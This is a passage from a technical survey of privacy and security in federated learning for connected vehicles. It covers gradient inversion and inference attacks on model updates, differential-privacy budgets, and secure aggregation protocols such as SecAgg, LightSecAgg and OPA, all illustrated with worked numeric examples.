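3. Correct list of contributors. The list names every car whose update is in the sum and no others, and the server cannot leave out an update that arrived on time. The system fails if a car with a signed receipt for its update is missing from the list, or if the list includes a car that sent nothing.
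4. One model for all. Every car in a round trains from the same model. The system fails if two cars calculate different fingerprints (short codes derived from the parameters) for their copies and training continues. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), users compare authentication codes that they receive through several servers and stop if any differ.
5. Recovery from dropouts. A round still produces a sum if a set number of cars leave at any step. The system fails if a round within that limit produces no result. If the server stops, another server must finish the round, or the cars must be able to start again without exposing their updates.
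6. Admission of real vehicles. Every update comes from a registered car, and each car counts once. The system fails if an update from a laptop without a valid key enters the sum, or if one car enters it under two names. Posing as several participants is a Sybil attack, one of the main threats covered in a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*.
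7. Bounded influence. A set number of lying cars cannot shift the model beyond a set limit. The system fails if adding that many lying cars to a test run makes a dangerous error, such as reading water as dry, more common than the limit allows. Filtering out unusual updates guarantees nothing once attackers exceed the tolerated share of the fleet, as *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges.
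8. Completion within the contact window. A car finishes every step that needs a connection, including the security steps, before it leaves coverage. The system fails if, at normal traffic speeds, more cars run out of time than requirement 5 allows.

### Where the requirements conflict

Keeping each car's updates private conflicts with limiting how much any one car can influence the model. *FedTrident* finds poisoned updates by examining how each car changed the last layer of the network. It also keeps a running total of each car's contributions so that it can subtract them if the car turns out to be malicious. Secure aggregation hides this information from the server.

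Excluding repeat offenders creates another privacy problem, because the server has to recognise a car from one round to the next. To prevent tracking, vehicles use temporary identities that last minutes to hours. A training run that spans weeks of commuting would need a longer-lasting identity, which would let the server record when the car passed each roadside unit. A public list of contributors could create a similar record.

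Recovering from dropouts can expose a late car's update. Suppose the server stops waiting for car C and obtains the sum of A's and B's updates, 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. C's update then arrives, and the server obtains the sum of all three, 0.7. Subtracting the first sum from the second reveals C's update, −0.1. Del Pozzo and colleagues avoid this by never letting the groups in a round overlap, so a late car's update has to wait for a later round with a new group.

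Suimon and colleagues point out that asynchronous training conflicts with the requirement that all participants receive the same model, because they hold different versions by design. Cars could compare fingerprints only with others that downloaded the same version, but there may be few of them. Nautilus causes a similar problem even when training in rounds, since it sends the model at 8, 16 or 32 bits per parameter depending on each car's bandwidth. Comparing fingerprints also fails to catch a server that sends the same doctored model to everyone. Cars therefore need evidence that each new model follows from the previous one and a correct sum.

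The contact window limits how much the system can check. Generating a proof for a Nautilus spot check takes three to five seconds on a mid-range vehicle chip, so the check can cause dropouts, mostly among fast cars.

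## What can an edge server learn from a vehicle's model update?

A vehicle computes its model update from data such as images and routes. The update does not contain this data, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct it from the update, which is called gradient inversion. An attacker seeking less information can check whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), recognise which vehicle sent an update (identity inference) or work out where its journey began (origin inference). A curious edge server can try all of these attacks on any update that arrives without cryptographic protection.

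### Rebuilding the training data

After a single training step, the update is the negative gradient multiplied by the step size. A server with the step size can therefore compute the gradient, and for some models it can recover the data by division. In a linear layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight and adds a number called the bias. The gradient for a weight is an error signal multiplied by the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the input.

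If an image has two pixels, with values 0.2 and 0.8, and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.4 and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the pixel values (0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8).

If a second image, with pixels 0.6 and 0.4 and an error signal of 0.3, activates the same neuron, the gradients add up to 0.28, 0.52 and 0.8. Dividing the first two by the third gives the attacker 0.35 and 0.65, a blend of the two images that is closer to the one with the larger error signal.

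This shortcut returns pixels only if the linear layer comes first in the network, and most image networks begin with other kinds of layer. The attacker then has to search for an image that fits. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Infer the labels of the training images from the gradient.
2. Create an image of random pixels.
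3. Feed it through the same model and compute the gradient it would have produced.
4. Measure how far this gradient is from the vehicle's, and add a penalty if the image looks unnaturally noisy.
5. Change the pixels slightly to reduce the total, and go back to step 3.

In their tests the attacker already had the labels and repeated the loop 24,000 times.

### What makes reconstruction harder

Guo and colleagues divided inversion attacks into three families and tested each on 64 images per dataset:

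| Family | Method | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Adjusts a guessed image until its gradient matches | Only the model and the update | Fair copies of small images from small batches, poor ones otherwise |
| Generation | Produces the guess with an image generator | A generator or dataset close to the private images, or a model with an unusual activation function | Often a plausible image of the right kind, but not the original |
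| Analytics | Calculates the inputs directly | A dishonest server that alters the model | Almost every image, exactly |

Larger batches and higher-resolution images both made reconstruction worse for the optimisation attack. Guo and colleagues derived a limit on the error that grows with the square root of both the batch size and the number of pixels, so quadrupling the batch size doubles the limit. Their proof assumes a smoother problem than that of a deep network, but the experiments showed the same trend.

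Images with the same label were also hard to separate. With four small images in a batch, the similarity between copies and originals (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.74 when all the labels differed to 0.41 when they were all the same. A well-trained model leaked less than an untrained one, because its gradients for different images resemble each other. The type of network mattered even more than the batch, as a single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 was from the smaller ResNet-18.

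Generators posed little threat in these tests. One of them, when given the label, produced equally convincing pictures after the researchers replaced the real gradient with random noise, so its pictures revealed almost nothing about the update. Another attack needed a dataset resembling the private images. Guo and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic, but it is easier to meet on roads, where the server's operator can photograph the same streets.

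When a vehicle trains for many steps, the server sees only the total change. Guo and colleagues conclude that this protects the data by itself. Their results on small photographs, with batches of 16, support a narrower conclusion:

| Passes over the local data | Similarity if the server knows the training settings and replays them | If it guesses the settings | If it treats the update as one gradient |
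|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Five passes gave no more protection than one against a server that knew the settings. An edge server would normally know them because it or the manufacturer chose them. Smaller batches increased protection here, the reverse of the single-step result. With one pass and one image per batch, the similarity fell to 0.30, presumably because the vehicle takes more steps over the same images.

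An attacker who replays the training needs more computation for each additional training step. *NL-SME* (2025) avoids this by comparing gradients at only two points per iteration, however long the vehicle trained, so the computation required may not protect vehicles for long.

Large batches have also become a weaker defence. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with every label, from an honestly trained network. Earlier single-round attacks recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model's parameters. The new method borrows from erasure-correcting codes, which rebuild lost data from overlapping mixtures by using each recovered piece to help isolate the next. The result applies to vehicles that send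 the gradient of one batch, but does not cover updates made by many local steps.

### Servers that choose the model

A dishonest server can make the division trick work on large batches. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts a linear layer at the front of the network and sets each neuron to respond only to images above a certain brightness. If one neuron responds to three images and its neighbour, with a slightly higher threshold, responds to only two of them, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves the gradients of the third image. With 1,000 such neurons, the attack recovered 61 of the 64 ImageNet images in a batch exactly.

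They consider this attack impractical because a participant can see the extra layer. But if the carmaker runs the server, the company that could add the layer would also be the one checking for it.

Training a small added module shrinks a foundation model's update and gives the attacker fewer numbers to work with. Guo and colleagues found that an attacker could still rebuild small images from these modules but failed on larger ones. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) later improved the attack in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, which studied vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches. Attackers often recovered the patches in the wrong places, so the server in this attack specifies extra trainable parameters that encode each patch's position in every layer. The gradients of these parameters reveal how the patches fit together.

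| Images behind the update | Similarity without the position parameters | With them |
|---|---|---|
| One small photograph, one step | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| One face, 128 pixels square, one step | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Batch of four small photographs, one step | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 16 small photographs, several steps | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

The gain was smaller with batches of 16 or 32. Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it announces the extra parameters as part of the design. They report that these parameters also improve the model. A car that checked only for undisclosed changes would accept these parameters. But the server chooses a design that leaks more, which goes beyond reading what honest training sends.

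These experiments used images of everyday objects, faces and, in one of Badiya and colleagues' tests, 64-by-64-pixel photographs of cars, but none from a car's outward-facing cameras. Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) trained on pictures of drivers in *SecureDrive-FL*, but they measured how interception and poisoning affected accuracy. There appears to be no published inversion test on road scenes.

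High resolution should make road images harder to rebuild. A frame of 1,600 by 900 pixels has about 29 times as many pixels as the ImageNet images in these tests, which would raise Guo and colleagues' error limit more than fivefold. But consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so even a rebuilt image that blends several of them could show a recognisable street.

### What two versions of the shared model reveal

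When the server changes the model after every single report, as in FedAsync, anyone who holds two successive versions can calculate what the vehicle sent. Rearranging FedAsync's update rule gives

vehicle's model = (new model − (1 − a) × old model) / a

In the earlier example, each report had weight a = 0.2, and vehicle A moved the shared value from 1.0 to 1.12. The formula gives (1.12 − 0.8 × 1.0) / 0.2 = 1.6, exactly the value A sent. Vehicle B then moved the shared value to 1.136, and the formula gives (1.136 − 0.8 × 1.12) / 0.2 = 1.2, the value B sent. The same calculation recovers every parameter in an update, apart from small rounding errors.

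The server already has the uploads, so this leak matters because other parties can exploit it. A curious vehicle that downloads both versions of the shared model learns as much about vehicle A's update as the server does, even if A encrypted its upload. A car parked beside the roadside unit could collect every version. *LATTEO* (2025) describes a curious server or participant that records the shared model's changes and attacks after training has ended.

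The attacker computes the vehicle's update by subtracting the model version the vehicle started from from its trained model. Vehicle B started from 1.0, not 1.12, so its update was +0.2. An attacker who does not know the starting version can try the few most recent ones. The inversion attack in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) takes the starting parameters, the trained parameters and the number of examples as its inputs.

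Hiding the value of *a* offers limited protection. If a vehicle trained from the latest version, the difference between the two shared models is its update multiplied by *a*. That difference has the same direction as the update but a different length, and some inversion attacks, including the optimisation attack that Guo and colleagues tested, compare only directions.

Missing a version hinders the attacker more. Someone who sees the shared value go from 1.0 to 1.136 without seeing 1.12 knows only that 0.16 × A's value + 0.2 × B's value = 0.496, which is true of many pairs of values. *Quantification of the Leakage in Federated Learning* (2019), an early study of a simplified logistic regression, likewise found that a curious participant could infer all of the others' data in synchronous training, but only constraints on it in asynchronous training. That result does not apply to a server that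 publishes the model after each report.

The server can limit this leak by combining several updates before it publishes the model. With FedBuff and a buffer of ten, subtracting one published version from the next reveals the average of ten updates, though nine colluding vehicles could still work out the tenth's update. A vehicle can also add noise before uploading. Subtraction doesn't remove this noise, so the attacker recovers only the noisy model.

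### Recognising a vehicle or its starting point

Many useful attacks don't require recovering a picture. Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data. It works because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on, for instance by giving more confident answers. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods that combine cryptography with noise, point out that encrypting the training does not prevent this attack, because the finished model still carries traces of its training data. A positive result could show that a car had photographed a particular street, and so had been there.

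In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested identity inference, in which a server works out which client sent an update. The server collected updates from ten clients for eight rounds and used them to train classifiers to tell the clients apart. It then matched updates from the next 12 rounds to their senders with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker with this ability could recognise a car that had changed its pseudonym.

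Akarma and colleagues tested the attack on motion-sensor recordings of 30 people performing six activities, in place of data from a car's motion sensors. They gave each client a different mix of activities rather than one person's recordings, and the attacker may have recognised the mix. A commuter's usual mix of roads could be just as distinctive, but nobody has shown this with real driving data.

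The paper also reports that clipping, a defence that takes little computation, reduced the attacker's accuracy from almost 1.0 to 0.127. Clipping shortens any update longer than a set limit. The attacker scales every update to the same length before classifying it, so removing differences in length between the clients' updates cannot explain the drop, although Akarma and colleagues give that as the reason. For example, clipping the update (3, 4), which has length 5, to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and the attacker's scaling gives the same result without clipping.

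Clipping changes the shared model, and therefore later updates, but it is not obvious why that would make clients indistinguishable when the model's accuracy stayed at 0.944. Some other difference between the two experiments may be responsible. In Badiya and colleagues' inversion tests, clipping barely changed the similarity, which was 0.77 with clipping and 0.79 without. Until someone explains why clients became indistinguishable, or repeats that result, clipping alone is not a dependable way to hide a vehicle's identity.

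Another defence, proposed by Akarma and colleagues, is to split clients into small groups, each with its own model. With three clients in a group, the attacker's accuracy was 0.33, no better than guessing among them. The argument that grouping limits the attacker to chance assumes that updates within a group look alike, but in the undefended test, clients' updates were easy to tell apart. A roadside unit would need to check this assumption before treating the vehicles in its coverage area as a group.

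The origin attack by Salehi and colleagues is closer to driving. It uses their simulation of 50 cars learning to choose routes, with the cars divided equally among ten starting roads. The curious roadside unit can link updates from the same car across rounds but sees no journeys. It proceeds as follows:

1. It invents 60 test situations, placing a car on each of the network's 30 one-way road segments in empty and in busy traffic.
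2. It runs every received model on these situations and records how the model's scores for the three possible turns differ from the shared model's. This gives 180 numbers per update.
3. It runs its own simulations of the same road network, where it knows where every car started, and trains a classifier on the results.
4. It applies the classifier to the real updates and combines the evidence from successive rounds.

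| Rounds observed | No protection | One-bit updates with independent noise | One-bit updates with paired noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 11% | 13% |
| 50 | 77% | 11% | 15% |
| 100 | 91% | 22% | 30% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time. In the paired version, two cars draw opposite noise so that part of it cancels in the average. Results for the two protected methods varied too much across the three simulation runs to rank them on privacy. Both did far better than no protection, even though their smaller uploads arrived more often and gave the attacker more uploads to analyze.

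Another attacker had no simulations to learn from but knew the starting roads of ten of the 50 cars, one for each road. It did worse, identifying 69% of the other cars' starting roads without protection and 12% to 13% with protection.

An edge server can try to infer which street a car leaves from each morning without reconstructing any journey. This avoids the difficulty of applying inversion methods built for images, which do not carry over easily to routing. A routing model learns from sequences of positions, turns and travel times, and *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that image-style reconstructions can produce sequences that break the rules of the environment, such as a car jumping between unconnected roads.

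Accuracy against the protected updates rose in later rounds because each round added new noise while the car's starting road stayed the same. Averaging a car's updates across rounds therefore cancelled some of the noise and kept the information about the starting road.

### Measuring protection with differential privacy

Results like these describe one attacker. Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn. A randomised procedure satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any set of possible outputs,

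probability with the first dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the second + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, epsilon (ε), sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. Ignoring delta, the output can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 73% with a budget of 1, 98% with a budget of 4 and 99.995% with a budget of 10. Above a budget of about 10, differential privacy guarantees very little protection, although a particular attack may still fail.

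In the standard method, the vehicle first clips its update to a known maximum length, then adds random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to every parameter. The noise level, s, is the typical size of this noise divided by the clipping limit. Clipping alone does not guarantee privacy, but without it nobody could determine how much noise is enough.

Each further upload gives the attacker another look, so the budget grows with the number of rounds, T. The accounting formula in Akarma and colleagues' paper, with its minimum worked out, is

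ε = T / (2s²) + 2 × √(T × ln(1/δ) / (2s²))

For 20 rounds, a noise level of 1 and a delta of one in 100,000, this is 10 + 2 × √(10 × 11.5), or about 31. Here is what the formula gives for the paper's other settings:

| Noise level s | Budget from the formula | Budget printed in the paper | Accuracy of the trained model | Accuracy of the identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | No guarantee | None | 94.4% | 12.7% |
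| 0.1 | 1,215 | 296 | 93.0% | 14.8% |
| 0.2 | 357 | 74 | 89.6% | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | 83 | 12.1 | 66.5% | 15.8% |
| 1.0 | 31 | 31.4 | 38.2% | 14.8% |

The printed budgets match the formula only in the last row. They also rise from 12.1 to 31.4 as the noise doubles, which is impossible because more noise cannot weaken the guarantee.

Akarma and colleagues recommend noise levels between 0.1 and 0.2, where the model remains accurate. They acknowledge that the formal privacy guarantee is loose at these levels. With privacy budgets of 357 to 1,215, it is too weak to be useful in practice. The attack results don't support adding noise either, because the attack had already failed with clipping alone and did slightly better with noise added.

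The privacy budget of 31 at a noise level of 1 may be an underestimate for a server that sees each update separately, because two clipped updates can point in opposite directions and so differ by twice the clipping limit. Correcting for this raises the budget to 83. Even without the correction, a budget of 1 over 20 rounds would require a noise level of about 22, and the model had already lost most of its accuracy at a noise level of 1.

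Smaller amounts of noise can still defeat particular attacks. When Badiya and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gradients, the similarity of their reconstructions to the original data fell from 0.79 to 0.03. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it fell only to 0.31. Such tests are evidence about known attacks, but a stronger attack could overturn their conclusions, as happened with large batches.

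### Budgets per parameter, per upload and per vehicle

A privacy budget is hard to interpret without knowing what it covers. Salehi and colleagues ran their origin attack with a budget of 0.3, which is less strict than it sounds because it applies to only one parameter in one upload. They used a looser budget of 1 per parameter for the main routing tests over a simulated radio link, so the attack results do not describe the protection in those tests.

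In their scheme, training may move a parameter by at most 0.02, the clipping radius, from its shared value. The vehicle reports one bit, "up" or "down", chosen at random with odds that depend slightly on the true change. With a privacy budget of 1 per parameter, the server reads the bit as +0.043 or −0.043. If the true change is +0.01, the vehicle sends "up" 62% of the time, and the expected reading is +0.01. A single bit reveals little about the true change, but when 50 cars choose their bits independently, the average has a typical error of about 0.006, which is accurate enough for training.

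The server, however, receives all 29,653 bits together, and they all reflect the same journeys. Adding up the privacy budget of 0.3 per parameter gives 8,896 for the whole upload. The tighter accounting that Salehi and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper could not bring this below about 1,300. Budgets this large fall far short of guaranteeing the origin attack's low success rate, which is therefore an experimental finding.

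Salehi and colleagues also calculated the error that would result from a privacy budget of 1 for a whole upload. Each parameter would then have a budget of only about 0.0012, making "up" and "down" so nearly equally likely that the server has to read each bit as about +33.8 or −33.8 to get the right average. With 50 cars, the typical error per averaged weight is about 4.8, or 4.4 with their best paired noise. Training may change a weight by at most 0.02, so the error is more than 200 times the largest possible signal. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 2.8 million cars in the same round. They did not train a routing model at this setting.

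A privacy budget may also apply to only a single image. Gül and colleagues clip the gradient of each training example, so their guarantee concerns whether one picture of a driver was in the data. A driver who appears in hundreds of similar pictures gets much weaker protection. Their budget of 4 is for one round, and they report a total of about 48.9 over 120 rounds.

Drivers would probably care most about a privacy budget that covers everything their car sends over months. Suppose a commuter's car uploads twice every working day for six months, about 250 times, and each upload has a budget of 1. Simple addition gives a total of 250. With Gaussian noise, the formula above gives about 21, which is still too high to be reassuring. Keeping the six-month total at 1 would require about 16 times as much noise in each upload as keeping a single upload at 1.

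A car may upload to dozens of roadside units with different operators, none of which sees the car's total privacy loss, so the car itself would have to track that total and stop contributing when it reaches a set limit. Estimates of privacy loss are often lower when records are selected at random, because an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was used learns less from the result. An edge server knows which cars uploaded, so the lower estimate does not apply to hiding a car's participation from that server.

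Noise reduces accuracy much less if each vehicle doesn't have to add enough to protect itself alone. For simple counts, Capano and colleagues explain that the error of the total grows with the square root of the number of participants when each adds its own noise, but does not grow when a trusted party adds noise once to the total. They cite a Google system for collecting usage statistics that used the first approach and failed to detect a signal shared by a million users, despite billions of reports.

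For Salehi and colleagues' routing model, Gaussian noise added once to the sum of the cars' updates would need a typical size of about 33.8 per parameter to meet a privacy budget of 1. With 50 cars, that leaves an error of about 0.7 in the average, still far above 0.02. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 1,700 cars, compared with 2.8 million when each car adds its own noise. One roadside unit doesn't have 1,700 cars in range, but a cloud server that merged the sums of many units could reach that number.

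A single dose of noise can protect the sum without a trusted server. Each car can add a small share of the noise, too little to protect it alone, if cryptographic masks let the server see only the sum of the updates. Cars that drop out then weaken the privacy guarantee as well as the model. If half the cars leave before uploading, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is only about 71% of its intended value, so the remaining cars get less protection than promised unless each added extra noise in advance.

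## How can updates be added together unread when vehicles drop out or arrive late?

Most secure aggregation schemes hide updates with masks, which are random numbers that each vehicle adds to its update before uploading it. The server then has to remove the masks from the sum, even if some of the vehicles have driven away.

### Masks that cancel in pairs

Vehicles A, B and C from the earlier example have updates of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.1. Masking needs whole numbers, so the vehicles express them in tenths as 6, 2 and −1. They keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so every result lies between 0 and 100, and −1 becomes 100. Because the numbers wrap around, a random mask makes every possible upload equally likely, whatever the update.

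Each pair of vehicles agrees on a secret random number: 37 for A and B, 60 for A and C, and 81 for B and C. One vehicle in each pair adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

| Vehicle | Update | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +37, +60 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −37, +81 | 46 |
| C | −1 | −60, −81 | 60 |

The uploads add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7, or +0.7 in the original units. If C drives off before uploading, the server has only 2 + 46 = 48, although A's and B's updates add up to 8. The server can't use the 48 because it still contains the 60 and the 81 that C's upload would have cancelled.

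In practice, vehicles need a mask for every parameter. Each vehicle publishes a public key through the server, and each pair derives a shared secret from one vehicle's private key and the other's public key. A pseudorandom generator then expands that secret into millions of masks. For a weighted average, each vehicle multiplies its update by its number of examples, then masks and uploads both the result and the number of examples.

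### Splitting a secret into shares

When C drops out, the others must restore C's masks, which none of them may know in advance. Shamir's secret sharing makes this possible. Suppose C's secret is 42. C picks a random slope, say 17, and computes points on the line 42 + 17x. The shares for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 59, 76 and 93.

Any two shares determine the line. The first two differ by 17, so the secret is 59 − 17 = 42. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through that point can start from any value. To require three shares, C would use a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds need higher-degree curves.

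Holders can also add their shares of different secrets. If A splits the secret 10 with a slope of 5, its first two shares are 15 and 20. The first holder adds 59 and 15 to get 74, and the second adds 76 and 20 to get 96. These totals lie on a line that starts at 52, the sum of the two secrets. The holders can therefore reveal the sum without revealing either secret.

### Missing, or only late

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) combined the two techniques in a protocol for phones, often called SecAgg. Before uploading, each participant splits its private key into shares and sends one encrypted share to each of the others through the server. If C then fails to upload, the server collects shares of C's key from A and B, rebuilds the key and computes C's masks. Subtracting 60 and 81 from 48 gives −93, which wraps around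 to 8, the correct sum for A and B.

This recovery step lets the server read C's update if C was only late. When C's upload of 60 arrives, the server already has the masks and can add them back: 60 + 60 + 81 = 201, which leaves 100, or −1, C's update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), which presents an earlier version of the protocol, points out that this can happen even if the server follows every rule. Late uploads would be routine on a congested roadside link.

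To fix this, each vehicle adds a second mask, a random number that no other vehicle's mask cancels, and splits it into shares as well. If C's second mask is 25, it uploads 85 instead of 60. If the server removes the pairwise masks, it is left with 24, which is C's update plus 25. The other vehicles release shares of a vehicle's private key if its upload is missing, or shares of its second mask if the upload arrived, but never both.

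A dishonest server could collect both kinds of share by telling some vehicles that C had dropped out and others that C's upload had arrived. Bonawitz and colleagues counter this by raising the number of shares needed to restore a secret. They require shares from more than half of the participants if the server is only curious, two-thirds if it lies about dropouts, and four-fifths if it can also read some participants' memory. With 20 cars, about nine, six or four can drop out, respectively. The 2017 version adds a step in which participants sign the list of those remaining and check one another's signatures before releasing shares.

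Each masked number also needs enough bits to hold the sum of all the cars' values, so that the sum does not wrap around by accident. By the 2016 paper's formula, 20 cars with 16-bit values must each upload 21 bits per parameter, an increase of 31%. The relative increase is much larger for one-bit values, because a sum of 20 of them needs five bits. The one-bit update for ResNet-18, the 11.7-million-parameter network used earlier, would grow from 1.5 to 7.3 MB.

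In the routing simulation by Salehi and colleagues, each parameter would need six bits with 50 cars, which would enlarge the signed upload from 8.65 to about 27 kilobytes. The simulated radio link already failed about half the time at 23 kilobytes. Keys and shares would add about 11 kilobytes per car in other messages.

### Why pairwise masks fail in asynchronous training

Pairwise masks cancel only if both partners use the same secret number and their uploads enter the same sum. In synchronous training, each round has a fixed group and new secrets, so these conditions can be met. In asynchronous training, B may have started from version 4 of the model and C from version 6. If B adds its secret number for version 4, which is 81, and C subtracts its number for version 6, which is 13, an unwanted 68 remains in the sum. C's update may also not be in the buffer when the server empties it.

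Using the same masks for every version wouldn't solve this, because the server could subtract one of B's uploads from the next to remove the mask and see how B's update had changed.

FedBuff, the buffered method described earlier, avoids the problem by adding up the updates in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the server's processor that the operator can't see into. So, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *LightSecAgg* that this requires special hardware with limited memory.

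### Recovering the sum of the masks

In LightSecAgg, each vehicle adds a mask to its update, and the masks do not have to cancel one another. The vehicles help the server compute the sum of the surviving vehicles' masks, which the server subtracts from the sum of their uploads.

Suppose A draws the mask 30 and B draws 50. Each also draws a random filler number, 7 for A and 20 for B, and computes a piece for each vehicle by multiplying its mask by 1, 2 or 3 and adding the filler:

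| Owner of the mask | Mask | Filler | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 7 | 37 | 67 | 97 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 70 | 19 | 69 |

A uploads 6 + 30 = 36 and B uploads 2 + 50 = 52, for a total of 88. C also shares pieces of its mask but leaves before uploading. The server announces that A and B remain. A adds the pieces it holds of their two masks, 37 and 70, and sends 6. B adds 67 and 19 and sends 86. The difference between these totals is 80, the sum of the two masks. Subtracting it from 88 leaves 8, the sum of the two updates.

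If C's upload then arrives late, its mask still protects it, because the server knows only the sum of A's and B's masks. This works as long as A and B answer only once per round. If they also sent totals that included C's mask, the server could subtract one sum from the other to recover it.

The full scheme works if the number of dropouts plus the number of colluding vehicles is less than the number of participants. So and colleagues assume that everyone, including the colluding vehicles, follows the protocol.

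They tested it with 200 users on cloud machines comparable to smartphones, with a 1.2-million-parameter image network and links of 320 Mbit/s. SecAgg+ is a later version of SecAgg in which each user shares masks with only a few others. A round, including 23 seconds of training, took this long:

| Protocol | 10% drop out | 30% drop out | 50% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAgg | 1,048 s | 1,632 s | 2,216 s |
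| SecAgg+ | 471 s | 538 s | 608 s |
| LightSecAgg | 145 s | 145 s | 300 s |

SecAgg spent most of its time on the server, which had to regenerate masks for every missing user. This is less of a problem on a road than it appears from the table. The work grows with the square of the number of users, so 20 cars would need about a hundredth as much, and the cars can leave while the server calculates.

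LightSecAgg shifts more of the load to the radio link. Its pieces grow with the model, whereas SecAgg's shares are a few dozen bytes each. With 20 cars, of which 8 may leave and 5 may collude, each piece is a seventh the size of an update. A car sends 19 of them, or 2.7 times the size of its update, before it uploads the update itself. It can send them overnight on home Wi-Fi, but only if it knows which cars it will meet at the roadside unit the next day.

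### Adding updates of different ages

*Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to buffered training. Its protocol, BASecAgg, labels each mask and its pieces with the model version the vehicle started from. When the buffer is full, the server announces whose updates it holds and which versions they came from. Each reachable vehicle adds up the matching pieces and sends the total.

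Older updates count for less. An update with staleness τ has the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + τ)

Suppose the buffer holds A's update with staleness 0, B's with 1 and C's with 2. The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the weighted average is

(0.6 + 0.2/2 − 0.1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.36

compared with 0.23 without weights. Masked arithmetic cannot use fractions, so the protocol multiplies the weights by 64 and rounds them at random to a neighbouring whole number. C's weight, 21.3, becomes 22 a third of the time and 21 otherwise, which is right on average. The server multiplies each masked upload by its weight, and the vehicles multiply their pieces by the same weights, so the masks still come out of the sum.

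So and colleagues simulated 100 users with a buffer of ten updates and staleness of up to ten versions. On two sets of small images, accuracy was almost the same as with unmasked FedBuff. They had to tune how finely the updates were rounded, because coarse rounding lost information and very fine rounding made the sums wrap around.

The simulation did not test whether enough vehicles can still be reached when the buffer fills. Several minutes may pass between the first upload and the tenth. By then, most of the vehicles that hold pieces will have left the roadside unit's range and would have to answer over a mobile network.

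### One message and a committee

An ordinary car can avoid these later steps if a committee of other devices removes the masks. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), in *OPA*, short for One-shot Private Aggregation, designed a protocol in which each car sends a single message per round:

1. The car draws a short random seed, expands it into a full-length mask and adds the mask to its update.
2. It splits the seed into shares and encrypts one for each committee member.
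3. It sends the masked update and the encrypted shares to the server, then has nothing more to do.
4. The server forwards the shares. Each committee member adds up the ones it receives and returns the total.
5. The server recovers the sum of the seeds, expands it into the sum of the masks and subtracts that.

The last step needs a generator that expands the sum of two seeds into the sum of their masks. Multiplying by 3 does this. Seeds 10 and 20 give masks 30 and 60, and the sum of the seeds, 30, gives the mask 90. Anyone could undo that multiplication, so OPA multiplies the seed by a large public table of numbers and rounds the results, which is believed to be infeasible to reverse. Rounding introduces small errors in the sum of the masks, and the protocol encodes the updates so that these errors do not affect the result.

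If a car drops out before sending its message, nothing needs to be repaired. The limit for the committee is stricter, since the members who drop out or collude must total fewer than a third, which means at most three in a committee of ten.

OPA also has to stop the server from requesting several sums that involve the same upload. Suppose recovering a sum takes answers from seven of the ten members, and three members collude with the server. Recovering two different sums would take 14 answers, but the server would get only 13, because the seven honest members answer once each and the three colluding members answer twice.

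Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DISAGG*, dispense with masks. Each car splits the update itself into shares for a committee of "Aggregators", which add up the shares they receive and return the totals. This spares the cars and the server most of the cryptography but gives the committee much more data. The protocol assumes an honest-but-curious server. In a test with 100,000 clients and a model of 100,000 parameters, the times in seconds were:

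| | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary client, communication | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary client, computation | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Committee member, communication | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Committee member, computation | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Server, computation | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

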